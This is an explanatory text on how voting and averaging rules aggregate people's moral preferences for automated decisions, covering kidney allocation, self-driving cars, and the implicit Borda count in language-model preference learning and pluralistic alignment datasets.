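### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine averaging across two groups, assuming that everyone within a group has the same weights. They calculate how often the averaged model's choice matches the minority's in *disputes*, the pairs of options on which the groups disagree.

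They treat each set of weights as an arrow. Only its direction affects which option scores higher, since doubling all the weights doubles every score. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, two groups whose arrows are 90° apart disagree on half of all pairs, and groups 180° apart disagree on all of them. The minority's share of the disputes is

$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

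Suppose 70% of people have Ruth's weights for kidney patients, 1.5 for each decade of life gained and 0.5 for each child, and 30% have Omar's, 0.5 for each decade and 1.5 for each child. The average weights are 1.2 and 0.8. Ruth's and Omar's arrows are 53.1° apart, so the two groups disagree on about 30% of pairs. The arrow for the average weights is 15.3° from Ruth's, so Omar's group wins 15.3/53.1, or 29%, of the disputes, slightly less than its 30% share of the population.

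The shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. The last three columns of this table, calculated from the same formula, show the percentage of disputes that minorities of different sizes win.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Minority of 10% | Minority of 30% | Minority of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53° | 30% | 9% | 29% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
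| 150° | 83% | 2% | 13% | 26% |

At 180°, the minority wins nothing. Minorities therefore have the least influence when they disagree with the majority most often.

A proportionate share is a demanding standard, though, and averaging is still better for the minority than simple majority rule. If people voted separately on every pair, the minority would lose every dispute. Averaging takes account of how much each group cares about each feature, so Omar's group can win when the difference in children is large and the difference in years is small.

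Feffer and colleagues also give every arrow the same length, but fitted weights vary in size. Erratic answers produce small weights, so people who waver have less influence on the average. If Omar's group answered less consistently and its fitted weights were half as large, it would win 16% of the disputes instead of 29%. A builder could prevent this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length, but people with no clear preferences would then count as much as people with firm ones.

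### Strategic answers

So far, everyone has answered honestly. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can choose a report that makes the average point in exactly the direction it wants, whatever the minority reports. If Omar's group is honest, Ruth's group can report weights of 1.58 for each decade and −0.04 for each child. The average weights are then 1.26 and 0.42, which have the same 3-to-1 ratio as Ruth's true weights, so her group wins every dispute.

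Omar's group can respond by exaggerating too. The two groups reach an equilibrium when Omar's group claims a weight of −0.5 for each decade and Ruth's group claims −0.19 for each child, because neither can then gain by changing its report alone. Each group now claims to count against a patient something it actually values, yet the average still matches Ruth's true preferences. Whenever such an equilibrium exists, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly opposed and close in size, there is no equilibrium.

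Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group can manipulate an averaged model without coordinating, as long as they know how large the groups are and which way the average leans. Few visitors to the Moral Machine would have known either. A few dozen people who allocate food donations and know each other's views might know both, so the small panels that produce the best individual models may also be the easiest to manipulate.

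One alternative Feffer and colleagues discuss is to take the median of everyone's weights for each feature instead of the mean. In their two-group model, nobody then has a reason to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another version of the median, which minimizes the total distance to everyone's weights, does not generally prevent strategic answers.

A third option is *random dictatorship*, which applies the weights of one randomly chosen person. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are chosen, and a false one would then give them a worse outcome. Someone from a 30% minority is chosen 30% of the time. Omar's group would therefore win about 30% of the disputes if the hospital held a new draw for each patient, but all or none of them if it held a single draw. Critics object that random dictatorship leaves "too much to chance"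 and ignores everyone else's views. Feffer and colleagues suggest combining votes with discussion, which might resolve some disputes before a vote.

### Deciding only where people agree

A more cautious builder can let the machine decide only when agreement passes a threshold and otherwise defer to a person or a fixed rule. The Andersons' consensus requirement is one version of this. A higher threshold leaves fewer decisions to the machine. In the Andersons' test, GenEth would decide 61% of the questions if all five ethicists had to agree with it, 79% if four were enough, and 100% if three were.

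The machine also has to estimate agreement on cases that nobody has judged. A pooled model's probability is a poor guide to agreement. In the earlier waiting-time example, it was 65% for both the divided population and the one in which everyone had the same weak preference. With individual models, the machine can count how many people favor each patient. It would find 70% agreement in the divided population and 100% in the other. With a 90% threshold, it would defer in the first case and decide in the second.

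Answering errors can make the machine defer too often. Suppose everyone prefers the same patient but gives the wrong answer 14% of the time, the error rate estimated for kidney pair S2C1. Only 86% of the recorded answers would favor that patient, so a machine with a 90% threshold would defer even though everyone agrees. This design therefore needs stable answers as well as agreement, or enough repeated questions to correct for the errors.

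In a hospital, the machine can pass a disputed case to a doctor. If doctors' values vary as much as the respondents' do, a randomly assigned doctor will side with a 30% minority about 30% of the time, much like random dictatorship. But the doctor can also ask for information the survey left out, explain the decision and take responsibility for it.

A car in an emergency needs a fixed rule instead, such as staying on course. People who disagree about whom to spare would then have to agree on the rule, or at least accept it. A high threshold also lets a small minority block the majority. At a 90% threshold, only 11% of people can send a case to the fixed rule, which benefits whoever likes that rule's results.

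### Letting each user choose

If people can choose their own settings, they don't have to agree with one another, and only each person's own preferences need to be consistent. In the Andersons' care-home example, each resident could choose how long a robot should wait before fetching a nurse. A resident whose preference changes from day to day should be able to change the setting, and someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A may need help to find a setting they can accept.

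Letting each user choose the settings works less well when the consequences fall on other people. A hospital with one kidney to give cannot follow two users' settings if they select different patients. For self-driving cars, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that individual choice could create a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. They concluded that a mandatory setting would be in people's own interest.

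Suppose that in a population of a million, ten cars a year must each kill either their one passenger or three pedestrians. Everyone is equally likely to be any of these people. The table shows a person's yearly risk of death, per million.

| | Other cars minimize deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimizes deaths | 10 | 40 |
| Own car protects its passenger | 0 | 30 |

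Choosing a car that protects its passenger lowers a person's own risk by 10, whatever others choose. But if everyone chooses one, each person's risk is 30, compared with 10 if every car minimized deaths. People could therefore vote to make minimizing deaths mandatory, even though they would not choose that setting for their own car.

The argument assumes that people spend enough time as pedestrians. Someone who always rides would have no risk if every car protected its passenger and a risk of 10 if every car minimized deaths, so they would not benefit from the mandatory setting. The argument also assumes that people choose settings to protect themselves. If enough of them chose to minimize deaths for moral reasons, a mandatory setting would save fewer lives.

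### Rules that override preferences

Some rules apply whatever a survey finds, such as the German ethics commission's 2017 ban on weighing victims by personal features. Under this ban, a Moral Machine model would replace its counts of 20 character types with the number of people and the number of animals. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether features such as gender and profession should affect who lives.

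The ban conflicts with people's preferences less than the forced choices suggest, because most people preferred equal treatment regardless of gender, fitness or status when they could choose it. The main conflict is over age.

A forbidden feature can still influence a model if the builder deletes it from the data before fitting. Suppose respondents choosing between kidney patients care only about age and pick the younger patient 90% of the time. They don't care about a patient's other illnesses, but 80% of the patients with another illness are old, compared with 20% of the others. If the builder deletes age before fitting the model, respondents will appear to prefer the patient without another illness 74% of the time. The model will then penalize illness and so continue to disadvantage the old. If the builder instead fits the model with age included and then sets the weight for age to zero,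 the weight for illness will correctly be close to zero.

Rules and preferences can also work in sequence. In the system by Noothigattu and colleagues, the law already applies before the vote, and they suggest adding ethical principles over time. These principles would not have to settle every case, because the vote would settle the rest. Similarly, in the kidney exchange model by Freedman and colleagues, respondents' preferences only break ties, so disagreement among respondents cannot reduce the number of patients who receive a kidney.

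An overriding rule does not require respondents to agree on the features it covers, but it needs a justification independent of the survey. People who dislike its results may still dispute who had the authority to make it.

### The Borda count in language model training

Developers who train language models on many people's judgments also use a voting rule, often without choosing one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators differ in ways that the model's inputs don't include, ordinary preference learning ranks options by their Borda count. They define an option's Borda count as its average probability of winning a comparison, which produces the same order as the points system.

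The reason lies in how the computer fits the scores. If every pair of options appears equally often and there is no limit on the amount of data, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)=\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(a)-s(b))}}$$

for every option $a$. The left side adds up how often $a$ wins against each other option in the data, and the right side is what the model predicts. The right side increases with the score $s(a)$, so options that win more often on average must get higher scores.

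Suppose the 55 voters who ranked the options a, b, c and the 45 who ranked them b, c, a are annotators comparing three chatbot replies.

| Reply | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| b | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| c | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model gives b the highest score, although a majority prefers a to each of the other replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known flaw of the Borda count. It can also be an advantage, since nobody ranks b last, while 45 of the 100 annotators rank a last. A builder who wants compromise might choose the Borda count deliberately, but should know that the fitting procedure already applies it.

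Annotators can manipulate the result, as they can with averaged weights. If a's 55 supporters falsely rank c above b, the average for b falls to 45%, and a wins with 55%. Language models also have no fixed list of candidates, unlike elections. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that a model can write an enormous range of replies and changes while researchers collect the comparisons.

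Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* to detect hidden disagreement. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each reply a range of scores, for example a bell curve with its own average and spread. A wide spread warns the builder that people may judge the reply differently. For a whole dataset, they measure how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies themselves:

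$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the average scores}}{\text{variance of the average scores}+\text{average variance within replies}}$$

They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. When the model represented each reply's score as a bell curve, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgments, 0.77 for the harmlessness judgments and 0.53 for both together. The lower combined value reflected the conflict, even though the model had no information about which instruction each annotator had followed. Another version of the method gave lower values, 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the figures are useful for comparing datasets but not as absolute measures of agreement. A wide spread can also come from erratic answers, so a builder still needs to find out why people differ.

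Combining annotators' labels hides from ordinary training how much they disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that models trained on combined labels get the same reward for a decisive choice whether annotators largely agreed or were divided. A 3–2 vote then counts as much as a 5–0 vote. The paper recommends publishing each annotator's answers, as the makers of the HelpSteer2 dataset did after first releasing only averages.

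### Measuring what users disagree about

Recording who gave which answer is not enough if all the options are alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose from four replies. For most requests, the replies differed on one of two dimensions from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. For instance, a person who mentions a loss might prefer a reply about faith or a secular one.

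People's preferences varied widely within each country, while 21 language models answering the same requests in English nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive replies. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the range the models covered. People with scores outside that range might still be happy with the models. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose the ordinary reply from Llama, Meta's language model, over the three that the researchers had designed to differ, so people satisfied with ordinary replies had less effect on the result.

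The uniformity matters for training because developers usually ask people to compare replies that the models have written. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included one that leaned traditional, and 30% included one that emphasized security. Someone who wants such a reply often cannot choose it, so the disagreement will not appear in the data. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

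They then trained models to favor each end of the two dimensions. With ordinary sets of replies, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. With the more varied sets, they won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because another language model, GPT-4o, both labeled the training data and judged the results, the experiment shows that models can learn different values from varied replies, but not that people who hold those values would prefer the new models.

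Zhang and colleagues used the same method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, which lets researchers measure agreement on a single request. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to start modeling individuals. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. Researchers would need the same people to judge the same replies twice to measure how stable their choices are.

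A developer can use data from people who agree only in part to build personal settings or to estimate how a population is divided. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) takes the second approach and tests its predictions against real surveys. Its larger test set has 28,763 combinations of a country and a question, each with the recorded distribution of people's answers. Predicting that a country is split 60–40 does not require its people to agree, but the developer still has to decide whether a chatbot should give the majority's answer, present both answers, or choose between them at random.

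Other projects ask the public about a model's rules instead of its replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a process for collecting public input and using it to train a language model. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reports that people largely agreed with the document and that it made changes where they did not.

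This approach needs people to accept the same rules, even if they would weigh the considerations behind them differently. But people who accept the same general rule can still disagree about cases. Ruth and Omar could both endorse a rule that kidneys should go where they do the most good, yet choose different patients because Ruth counts years of life and Omar counts dependent children. A survey about rules therefore has to include specific cases to test whether people agree on what the rules require.
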